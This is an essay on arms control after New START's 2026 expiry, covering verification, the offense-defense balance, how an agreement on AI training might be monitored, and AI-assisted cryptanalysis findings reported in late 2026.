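New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, took effect in 2011 and expired on February 5, 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped each country's launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, to keep either side from holding a large reserve that it could quickly deploy to exceed the other limits.

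Each country could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. At some of them, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host could keep covered to hide their design. The inspectors learned the number they needed and little else, which eased the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead, though a bomber could carry 16 to 20. It also did not track warheads in storage, so either country could have exceeded the treaty's limits by loading them onto missiles it already had.

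Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty did. NTI's *The End of New START* recounts that the United States and Russia agreed to halt them during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to stay within its main limits. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* adds that he wanted France and Britain brought into the talks.

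In response, the United States withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. This left both countries knowing less about each other's forces and did not get American inspectors back into Russia. The State Department reported three times in a row that it had seen no Russian breakout but could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year after the treaty expired. President Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea," but his government never formally replied, and in January he said he would "just do a better agreement." The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that no treaty now caps the two countries' strategic weapons, for the first time since 1972.

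Two days after New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). That morning Trump had remarked that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. The United States has several hundred times that many warheads, and Trump added that deep cuts would be hard for him to make.

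China makes a replacement harder to negotiate. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, so China has less reason to accept a cap. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 by 2030. Perkovich writes that American planners feel they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and both countries are likely to respond to an American buildup.

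Let a, b and c be the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese forces. If the United States insists on matching both rivals together, a must be at least b + c. If Russia insists on equality with the United States, b must be at least a. Both conditions can hold only if c is zero, which would leave China with no forces. However good the inspections are, no limits can satisfy all three countries while they measure safety this way. They could agree if the United States decided that deterring two countries does not take twice as many weapons as deterring one.

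### Political change can start a pact or end it

Changes of US president affected New START at least twice. The first Trump administration balked at extending the treaty. Trump's successor, Joe Biden, agreed to the extension on February 3, 2021, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. Five years later, Trump was back in office and let it expire.

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes arms control more likely on average. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. When a country changes its leaders or faces unrest, its rivals become less sure how it will behave, which Vaynman says can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that used to trust an informal understanding may hedge by writing it down, with light monitoring, while those that had expected to be cheated may decide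 that a deal is now worth the risk if the monitoring is strict.

Political change can make a monitored pact acceptable by making a state less sure that its rival will cheat. Suppose the state gains 3 from a pact if the rival complies and loses 5 if it cheats. Monitors cost 0.3 and reduce the loss from cheating to 2. If the state is 90 percent sure that the rival will cheat, it expects to lose 4.2 without monitors and 1.8 with them, so it refuses either pact. If new leaders in the rival country bring that figure down to 50 percent, the state still expects to lose 1 from an unmonitored pact but to gain 0.2 from a monitored one, so it can sign even though it thinks they are as likely to cheat as to comply.

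The 1987 missile treaty fits this pattern. Three months before the signing, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had been studying Reagan's troubles at home after the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

Vaynman's theory explains how pacts begin, but political change continues after they take effect. The doubt that makes a hostile state worth testing can also make a cooperative one look less reliable. An agreement that depended on strict monitoring is in trouble when a later government expels the monitors. New START began with strict monitoring, which had stopped by the time the treaty ended.

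Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is less hopeful about the present because leaders are not afraid enough of what will happen without a deal. The Cuban Missile Crisis frightened an earlier generation into negotiating, but each year without nuclear use makes such fear harder to revive. Governments also worry that if they seem eager for limits, their rivals will demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine. Another crisis might help, but Weisiger warns that Russia could instead learn from it that nuclear threats work.

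Pacts can also be expensive at home. American presidents have usually needed the support of military leaders and two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, and have won it by funding weapons that the treaty does not cover. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the Nixon administration was using arms talks to "sandbag the Congress" into more military spending. Such spending is part of a pact's guarding cost and can cancel some of the savings from its limits.

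### When a weapon looks like an ordinary machine

Technology also affects what a pact can cover. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on two properties that Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe use to explain why rivals can limit some technologies and not others. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A pact needs closer monitoring when military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will also see much that they didn't come to check.

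| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits, with various kinds of monitoring |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles | Limits, checked by spies and satellites or by restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Nuclear material, chemical weapons | Some limits, often with close inspections |
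| Hard to tell apart | Widely | Drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since 1953 | Almost no limits |

Sorting twenty-four modern military technologies this way gives twenty-nine cases, because some changed category over time. Only five cases are in the bottom row, and only one of those produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing system of verification. Verification is difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the plant may hold trade secrets that an inspection could expose.

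Nuclear material belongs in the third row. A plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the 1968 Nonproliferation Treaty needed inspectors inside the plants. States could accept inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but in private talks with the United States they mentioned no danger to other parts of their defenses.

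Arms control became easier for missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and the United States demanded inspections of both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while space rockets had become larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the same change. Satellites improved within a few years of the missiles and rockets becoming distinct, so it is hard to say how much each development contributed.

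By contrast, limits on satellite weapons became harder to verify as technology changed. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials thought their own intelligence could find an orbiting bomb. During the 1970s, human spaceflight shifted toward space stations and craft that could maneuver to meet other objects in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Those talks failed in 1979, and two later attempts failed in the 1980s. If states had signed a pact in 1975 that assumed satellites were easy to identify, it would soon have become unverifiable, even if no member had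 cheated.

This way of sorting depends on judgments about how integrated a technology is, and knowing which talks failed could sway those judgments. It covers only five cases, and poor relations between the superpowers also contributed to some of the failures.

### Could rivals check an agreement on AI?

AI seems to belong in the bottom row by both tests. Military AI may look just like commercial AI from outside, and AI is spreading through both armies and economies. States could regulate how they use the technology instead of what they possess, but then others would learn of a violation only after the harm was done.

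Daley is somewhat more hopeful about one part of the technology, training the most advanced systems, because it takes thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and carry it out only under monitoring. Such a pact would provide warning but not restraint, since both sides could keep building stronger systems.

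| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centers are | What the chips are computing | Available now |
| Chip inventories | How much computing a country has declared | A secret cluster of chips | Would need an agreement |
| Data center logs | How operators used their chips | A run split among firms or countries | Would need an agreement |
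| Cryptographic reports from the chips | Whether a run stayed within the limit, without revealing how it worked | Runs on chips outside the system | Proposed, and unproven against a hostile state |

Daley also cites recent work that measures and reduces how much secret information leaks during verification. It succeeded on six narrow tasks, but this falls far short of a system that could withstand a determined government.

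Even perfect records of computing would not measure what an AI system can do. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a training run using one-eighth of the computing limit would produce an ability the limit was meant to prevent. Some systems also gain abilities without further training, by computing for longer when they answer a question. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, and the leading country could object each time.

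Timing is at least as difficult. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and the parties need 45 days to settle a dispute. If they exchange logs every 30 days, they can stop a prohibited run by day 75. If they exchange logs every 90 days, they settle the dispute on day 135. By then the developer has finished the system and had time to copy it, so the parties learn of the breakout too late to prevent it. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, quick challenges, and penalties agreed in advance.

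Better monitoring may also make agreement harder. Analysis that reveals a banned run can also reveal how fast a laboratory works or how quickly a country could mobilize its chips. A government that fears this will give inspectors less access, which will make its rival less sure of its compliance and lead the rival's domestic skeptics to demand more access. Daley compares this with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

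Some people in the AI industry want governments to act. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would put outside evaluators in the leading laboratories, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger system could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

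That charge is about who would benefit, and a rule can favor those who wrote it and still work, as the Washington treaty did for Britain and the United States. But a law like this binds only one country. Its evaluators could give the American government early warning, and the wait would add two or three months to the time available to respond. Without an agreement between the two countries, China would learn nothing from the evaluators and would not have to slow down.

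### A race that could end the competition

Daley doubts that the nuclear treaties are a good model for the strategic side of an AI agreement. Some of them rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If the leader in AI could win a permanent monopoly, there might be no comparable basis for restraint. The trailing side would welcome warning of the leader's progress, but the leader would lose part of its advantage by providing it.

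In Coe and Vaynman's formula, the more a successful cheat stands to win, the more violations the other side must detect. In the earlier example, a newly armed cheat could expect 5.5 of the 10 that the two sides were dividing, and the other side had to detect 27 percent of violations. If a successful cheat wins everything forever, the 5.5 rises to 10 and the required detection rises to 77 percent. Even perfect detection stops being enough once a cheat has about a 12 percent chance of succeeding within one period, down from 26 percent in the earlier example.

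Pacts deter cheating mainly because members fear how the others will respond, but a member that wins permanently by cheating has no reason to fear their response. A country that cheated on a nuclear treaty by building more missiles would still have faced a rival able to respond.

This argument is only as strong as the belief that a lead in AI would be permanent, and nobody knows whether it would be. Daley thinks a warning pact is most plausible when neither side can be sure a temporary lead will last. If neither side knew who was ahead, large stakes could also make both more willing to sign, since each would be giving up an even chance of winning everything to avoid an even chance of losing everything. But such a pact would be fragile, because one clear breakthrough could reveal who was going to win.

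### Machines as inspectors and enforcers

Automation might make it possible to inspect without spying. In Daley's scheme, a jointly governed technical body would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with inventories and other evidence. Each country could check what the body had collected, kept and passed on. If an AI system compared the records and released only a verdict on compliance, inspectors would have far fewer secrets to take home, avoiding much of the problem with the UN teams in Iraq.

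Both governments would still have to trust the system. They could build it together and publish its design while keeping its data secret, but each would search the design for hidden loyalties to the other. In doing so, each would also learn what the system tends to miss. Daley suggests that the two sides start testing such methods before they negotiate a treaty, as scientists from several countries did for the nuclear test ban. That work took two decades, which is probably too slow for AI.

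If the machine can also punish violations, deciding whether to punish them takes almost no time. It could, for example, shut down chips designed to run only with its permission. However, Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitors never make false accusations, and a real system would make some. If it raised a false alarm in 1 percent of months, it would have about a 70 percent chance of punishing an innocent country within ten years. Human review would catch some of these errors but bring back much of the delay.

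An AI-run institution with enough force behind it could also make the pact last. If most of the world's economic and military powers jointly set up the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, and gave it the means to defend itself, they could make upholding a treaty its lasting goal. The members would no longer have to guard against one another, but they would all have to trust the institution before giving it the power to stop them from breaking the treaty.

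### When a pact becomes a government

New START was not a singleton, since either member could leave on three months' notice. A pact that no member can leave is closer to one. If its enforcer can stop every member and outsider from building a rival force, it can prevent threats to its own supremacy, as Bostrom's definition requires. But the definition also requires control over matters such as taxes and territory, which an enforcer that only limited arms might not have.

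Dual-use technology makes such a narrow role hard to maintain. To prevent germ weapons, an enforcer has to decide what breweries and vaccine makers may do, and to prevent dangerous AI, it has to decide who may use large numbers of chips. The more military power depends on ordinary technology, the more of the economy the enforcer would have to control, until it was effectively a world government.

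It could still be fairly democratic. If the members could change its instructions by a vote, they would together be the highest authority, and the result would resemble Bostrom's world republic. But with no exit from the pact, a country that had grown stronger, or that the terms treated unfairly, could not demand better terms by threatening to leave and rearm, as it could in an ordinary pact. It would have to persuade the other members, who might be doing well under the old terms.

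## Does cheap defense let rivals stop arming?

Rivals would need neither inspectors nor a common government if each could protect itself for much less than it would cost the others to attack. The *offense-defense balance* is the relative cost of taking something and protecting it. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

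Suppose an attacker needs forces worth three times the defender's to conquer it, and two rivals each have forces worth 10. Either would need 30 to conquer the other, so both are safe. Each response to a buildup is also smaller than the last. If one side adds 9, the other can offset this by adding 3, and the first side can offset that by adding 1. If the defender instead needed three times the attacker's forces, the other side would have to add 27 to offset the 9, and the first side would then have to add 81. Jervis concludes that when defense has the advantage, states that are content with what they have can probably avoid an arms race, provided the level of security they demand is reasonable.

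The 3:1 margin protects a state against one equal rival, but a country three times as rich, or an alliance of three equals, could afford the 30. So Hobbes's worry about neighbors who combine still applies even when defense has a fairly large advantage.

When discussing the balance, Jervis also asks whether states do better to strike first or to wait, given the forces they already have. A first-strike advantage can turn a crisis into a war even when defense is cheap to buy. Glaser and Kaufmann treat that advantage as a separate concept, and the rest of this discussion is mostly about cost.

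### Jervis's four worlds

Cheap defense does more good if neighbors can recognize it as defense. Jervis combines the two conditions to describe four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A milder security dilemma: peaceful states can often all be safe |
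| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression may succeed; offensive arms give warning of it | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

Jervis places most of history in the top right. Fortifications and obstacles usually make attack harder, but the armies and mobile guns that support them can also advance. Neighbors can still learn something from how much a state spends on arms. A state with a smaller army than its rival is in no position to conquer it, at least for now. A large army is harder to interpret because the state may only be frightened, and a neighbor that treats it as an aggressor could start a needless arms race.

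Even the doubly stable world only makes homelands safe. After the First World War, France promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, which it could do only if it was able to attack Germany. A French spokesman said in 1930 that security also meant "the maintenance of the world's respect" and of a country's economic interests. Border defenses can't provide that kind of security, and two countries that both define security this way will probably clash.

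### Why arms remain when defense is cheap

The 3:1 example leaves out the cost of arms. In his 2018 article *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, James Fearon built a model in which states must pay for deterrence in every period that peace lasts. This expense makes war more tempting relative to peace, so deterrence takes still more arms. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend the model to cover wars as well as peace in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*.

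Suppose each of two equal states has an income of 1 per period and gets another 0.1 from its half of some disputed matters. Each period counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so permanent peace without arms is worth 11 to each side. Winning a war is worth 13.5, because the victor gains territory and never needs to arm again. An attacker can put a whole period's income into a surprise attack. Let a be the share of income that the defender spends on arms, and r the number of units of attack that match one unit of defense. The attacker wins with probability 1/(1 + r·a), so peace holds if

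11 − 10a ≥ 13.5/(1 + r·a)

With r = 2.5, arms worth 9 percent of income would be enough to deter an attack if peace were still worth 11. But spending 9 percent in every period lowers the value of peace to about 10.1, and deterrence then takes 13.5 percent. Spending that much lowers the value of peace again, and the required share keeps rising until it reaches 20 percent.

| Units of attack that match one unit of defense | Arms needed if paying for them did not lower the value of peace | Arms actually needed |
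|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 13.1% |
| 2.5 | 9.1% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.4% | No amount is enough |

In the last row, defense is twice as effective as attack, yet peace cannot last. For peace to last, defense has to be much cheaper than attack, and how much cheaper depends on the value of the prize. If war were so destructive that even certain victory was worth less than 11, nobody would need arms to deter a rival.

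Very cheap defense does not bring spending to zero either, because arms also help states get their way in disputes. Suppose the disputed matters are worth 0.2 per period in total, and each side's share of them is proportional to its arms. Under the contest formula, each side would spend a quarter of that total, or 5 percent of its income, which is about twice what deterrence requires in the top row. To save the difference, both would have to hold back, and each would have to see that the other was doing so. Cheap defense can make a pact to do this safer to sign, but the states would still need the pact.

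### When easier attack leaves states better off

A moderate defensive advantage might be worse than none if it can require heavy arms and still end in war. Bressler and colleagues argue that the welfare of states follows a U shape as attack gets easier. States do best when defense is very strong, because peace then requires little military spending. As attack gets easier, they have to spend more on deterrence until peace fails. Welfare is lowest in the middle, where arms are expensive and wars are long. Once attack has a clear advantage, making it even easier improves welfare somewhat.

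One reason is that extra arms matter less when the outcome depends mostly on who attacks. In the earlier contest between an attacker and a defender, spending fell from 25 to 9 percent of what was at stake when one unit of defense counted as much as nine of attack. It also fell to 9 percent when one unit of attack counted as much as nine of defense.

Wars also get shorter as attack becomes more effective relative to defense. Bressler and colleagues model a war as a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate. In their formula, when defense is three times as effective as attack, the chance of stalemate is three in four and the average war lasts four operations. When the two are equally effective, the chance is one in two and the average is two operations. When attack is three times as effective as defense, the chance is one in four and the average is one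 and a third.

Napoleon's campaigns illustrate both effects. In central Europe, where his troops could live off rich farmland and enemy capitals were close, he attacked at once with the army he had. He invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and larger, so in 1812 he spent months gathering supplies and an army of 685,000. Most of the men had died, deserted or been captured by the end of the campaign.

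Bressler and colleagues claim that a large shift toward attack can leave states better off than a peace in which they bear the burden of staying armed, because one side wins and the competition ends. For more than a century, Japan was divided among hundreds of warlords whose armies were loose bands of fighters, too unreliable to conquer and hold much land. In the late sixteenth century, three leaders built permanent armies, and one of them, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, used siege cannons to take castles quickly. Japan was at peace from the early seventeenth century until the 1860s.

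This argument assumes that the victor no longer needs to arm, which Hideyoshi's case doesn't support. By 1590 he had defeated or won over all his rivals in Japan, leaving perhaps the most powerful army in the world with nobody to fight. He had also gained many warlords' support by promising them riches from later conquests. In 1592 he invaded Korea, starting a six-year war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The model omits the guards, generals and restless allies that a sole ruler has to pay for, so it probably overstates what conquest saves. Bressler and colleagues urge caution and prefer voluntary federation to conquest where possible.

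### The balance can change as both sides spend more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that doubling both armies can change a great deal, whereas a fixed ratio such as 3:1 implies that it changes nothing. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, but extending it along the whole border may make it very hard to pass. In 1940 Germany invaded France through Belgium, around the end of the Maginot Line. France had left its Belgian border outside the line partly because of the cost.

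Their model of an invasion has a front with several points where the attacker might strike. The defender doesn't know which the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Only so many troops can fight usefully in one place. The following example has ten points, room for one unit of attackers at each, and a rule that one unit of defenders stops two units of attackers:

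| Forces on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two sides are equal in every row, yet the defender is in danger in all except the last. As both sides spend more, the attacker benefits first, by finding gaps to exploit, and the defender benefits later, by filling them. In the contest model, two rivals could cut their arms equally and keep the same odds, but here an equal cut from 5 to 2 would open both countries to invasion. A pact that limits armies could therefore make its members less safe.

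The last row also has a true security ceiling, which none of the contests had. A defender with 5 units has half a unit at each point, enough to stop the most attackers who can fit there, so it is safe from a rival with 5 units, 50 or 5,000. The ceiling depends on the length of the border, not the rival's wealth. But it also depends on the attacker coming only once, because a rival with 5,000 units could send wave after wave until the defenders ran out. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the general pattern to hold over repeated rounds, but they have not studied this in depth, and a ceiling that holds against any rival seems much more fragile than the pattern.

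### Can anyone tell who has the advantage?

Critics of offense-defense theory complain that scholars cannot agree on how to define the balance, let alone measure it. Some scholars count only military technology, while others include geography, tactics and even the morale of people defending their homes. Napoleon's campaigns suggest there is no single balance for an era, because the same army in the same decade had a large advantage against Prussia and a much smaller one against Russia.

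One reply is to define the balance more specifically. Garfinkel and Dafoe define it for particular opponents, a particular goal and a particular form of conflict. Glaser and Kaufmann argue that analysts can measure their cost ratio. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, use indicators drawn from Glaser and Kaufmann's work to assess Taiwan's use of drones against a possible Chinese attack. They find that drones could strengthen the defense by wearing down the attacker and complicating its supply, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its tactics. These findings are useful to a defense ministry, but they don't provide a ratio that Taiwan could use to decide when to stop buying.

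Scholars also reason in a circle if they infer from a short war that attack had the advantage, then use that advantage to explain why the war was short. A government deciding how much to spend needs to estimate the advantage before a war, when it can count guns and measure distances but can only guess how hard people will fight.

Another problem is that the same weapons can serve both attackers and defenders. Even a trench can help an aggressor. Germany overran part of France in 1914 and dug in, and the strength of the defense then made it very hard for Britain and France to push the Germans out. A French delegate to an interwar disarmament conference pointed out that a country fighting a defensive war might have to attack for strategic reasons. Jervis accepts that purely defensive forces are rare, but argues that peaceful states can be safe without them if defense has the advantage, because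 each state's arms then add more to its own security than they take from its neighbors'.

Leaders may also badly misjudge the balance between attack and defense. Prussia's quick victories in the 1860s and 1870–71 persuaded Europeans that attack had the advantage. Before 1914, governments armed heavily, recruited allies in advance, and believed that whichever army moved first would gain a lead the other could not overcome. Machine guns and trenches then produced four years of deadlock. Jervis thinks the doubly stable world would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if leaders had understood their weapons. Germany could have made itself safe with strong defenses on its eastern and western borders.

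Jervis's account of the navies in the First World War is a good reply to anyone who takes 1914 as evidence that the real balance between attack and defense has little effect on what states do. Everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it impossible to attack a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself and none rushed to strike first at sea. The same governments, in the same crisis, behaved differently where they understood that defense was strong. Cheap defense can therefore restrain states, but they have to recognize it. Bressler and colleagues note that past leaders often overestimated the strength of attack, as Japan did in China in 1937 and Iraq did in Iran in 1980. Rulers who make this mistake will keep arming even when defense is cheap.

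### Cryptography as the clearest case

Cryptography seems to avoid most of these problems. The defender's cost advantage is enormous, and anyone can calculate it. A 128-bit key has about 340 trillion trillion trillion possible values, and each additional bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all while adding almost none for the user. A user who wants a million times as much protection needs only 20 more bits. These are the exponential returns described in the earlier spending model, so a few more bits are enough to offset a much richer attacker.

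But the calculation assumes the attacker has no better method than trying every key, and nobody has proved this for the systems in general use. Many of these systems depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Their replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, include systems based on *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some questions about these grids seem very hard to answer without a secret key.

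Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattices, found by its unreleased AI models. The main result is a faster quantum attack on problems involving lattices with a certain algebraic structure. Two standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices of this type. The attack runs in *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning that its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger.

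As a simplified example, suppose the best known attack on a problem of size n takes 2ⁿ steps. Doubling n from 64 to 128 makes the attack about 18 billion billion times harder. Then suppose someone finds an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. The same doubling makes this attack only about 8,000 times harder. Defense still gets stronger as n grows, but each increase adds far less security than the designers expected.

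The new attack does not threaten the standards today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, finds in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the weakest versions of the two standards. The attack improves on earlier ones as one dimension of the problem grows, but the standards keep that dimension fixed and gain strength by adding components. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the special structure. On December 3, NIST (2026) issued a statement on what recent research implies for cryptographic security.

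The panel nevertheless expects the attack to improve soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Researchers had relied for years on this widely held assumption that certain logic problems cannot be solved much faster than by exhaustive search.

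Cryptographic systems already in use may be more vulnerable. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat and did not say which systems were weaker, but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to post-quantum systems faster. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) infers from the wording of the officials' recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. The discoveries themselves are not public, so this remains an inference.

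These events show that cryptography's advantage over attackers can shrink without anyone building a weapon, although even the new lattice attack needs far too much computation to break the current standards. A king who saw his neighbor casting siege cannons could thicken his walls in time, but a government may never learn that a rival has found a better algorithm. It also cannot strengthen the encryption on messages it has already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of reading it later, so a cipher that protects a fifty-year secret has to withstand mathematical advances made during those fifty years.

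Following CIRG's advice means devoting resources to defense. It recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support, designing systems so that users can quickly replace a broken cryptographic method, and standardizing alternatives based on different mathematics even if they are less efficient. It also encourages combining methods so that an attacker has to break all of them. The benefit of combining them depends on their not sharing a weakness, as with backup sites and AI guards. Nobody has ruled out a fast general way to solve problems whose answers are easy to check, and a practical version would break all such methods at once.

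### Building defenses on purpose

If technology affects the balance, people might improve it by choosing what to invent. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this in the essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called it *d/acc*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software, which protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. The proposal is attractive because each new defense helps those who adopt it whether or not their rivals cooperate, so it needs neither a treaty nor a singleton.

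It is harder to know which inventions count as defensive. A vaccine protects the public from a natural epidemic, but it could also protect an army that planned to spread the disease. Jervis adds that a state whose safety comes from being stronger than others can exploit them from a secure base, so a defense that reaches one country ten years before its rivals may alarm them as much as a weapon would. Advanced AI could also arrive too quickly for defenses to keep up, and in a 2025 follow-up essay Buterin considered a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power as a fallback. Enforcing such a cut would again require inspectors.

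Software security is a good test, because attackers and defenders can use the same tools to find flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe model a race to find them, in which the attacker can exploit only the flaws the defender has missed. As with the invasion, better tools help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds them at random. If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9 exploitable flaws on average. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5, and if each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9. When both find all ten, the attacker has none.

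A defender can find nearly all of a system's flaws and still be vulnerable. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side independently finds 99 percent of them, the attacker still has about ten that the defender missed, and one may be enough. Defenders do better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. If both find the same five out of ten, the defender can fix every flaw the attacker knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought in 2019 that automation could help either side at first, but would decisively favor defenders if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones. Their model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. In practice, a fix protects only those who install it, and replacing a cryptographic system across a government can take years.

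The evidence is inconclusive on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Many writers assume attackers do, but a Cato Institute commentary disputes this and notes that researchers never agreed on how to measure the balance. The discoveries announced in December 2026 are a mixed sign for defenders. AI companies found the weaknesses and told the government, but the warning helps only if defenders can replace the affected systems before someone less cooperative finds the same weaknesses.

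The American government has since tried to slow the search itself. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that by December 7 the NSA had imposed a shutdown of AI cryptography research on the companies and proposed rules for future work. A pause could give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems, but it also stops the research that first warned them, and foreign laboratories do not have to obey it.

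## Did secure nuclear forces end the demand for more weapons?

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical test of whether a state can reach a security ceiling while its rivals stay armed. A *second-strike force* is a nuclear force that can survive an enemy's attack and retaliate. It can't block incoming missiles, but an enemy gains nothing by launching them if retaliation will destroy its own cities. Jervis argues that this works much as if defense had the advantage, since both rivals can be secure at once and at fairly low cost. In 1978 he put the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than 1 percent of national income, and he considered most of that spending extra insurance.

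In a contest, a side has to respond when its rival doubles its arms. With second-strike forces, a state needs enough warheads to hit the enemy's cities after absorbing an attack, and the number of cities does not grow when the enemy builds more warheads. Once enough warheads would survive and get through, building more should be pointless. Waltz therefore thought it made little sense to compare the sizes of two nuclear forces if neither side could hope to disarm the other. This safety depends on the enemy's leaders wanting to survive and controlling their own weapons, and it does not protect against a launch by mistake.

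### How many warheads are enough?

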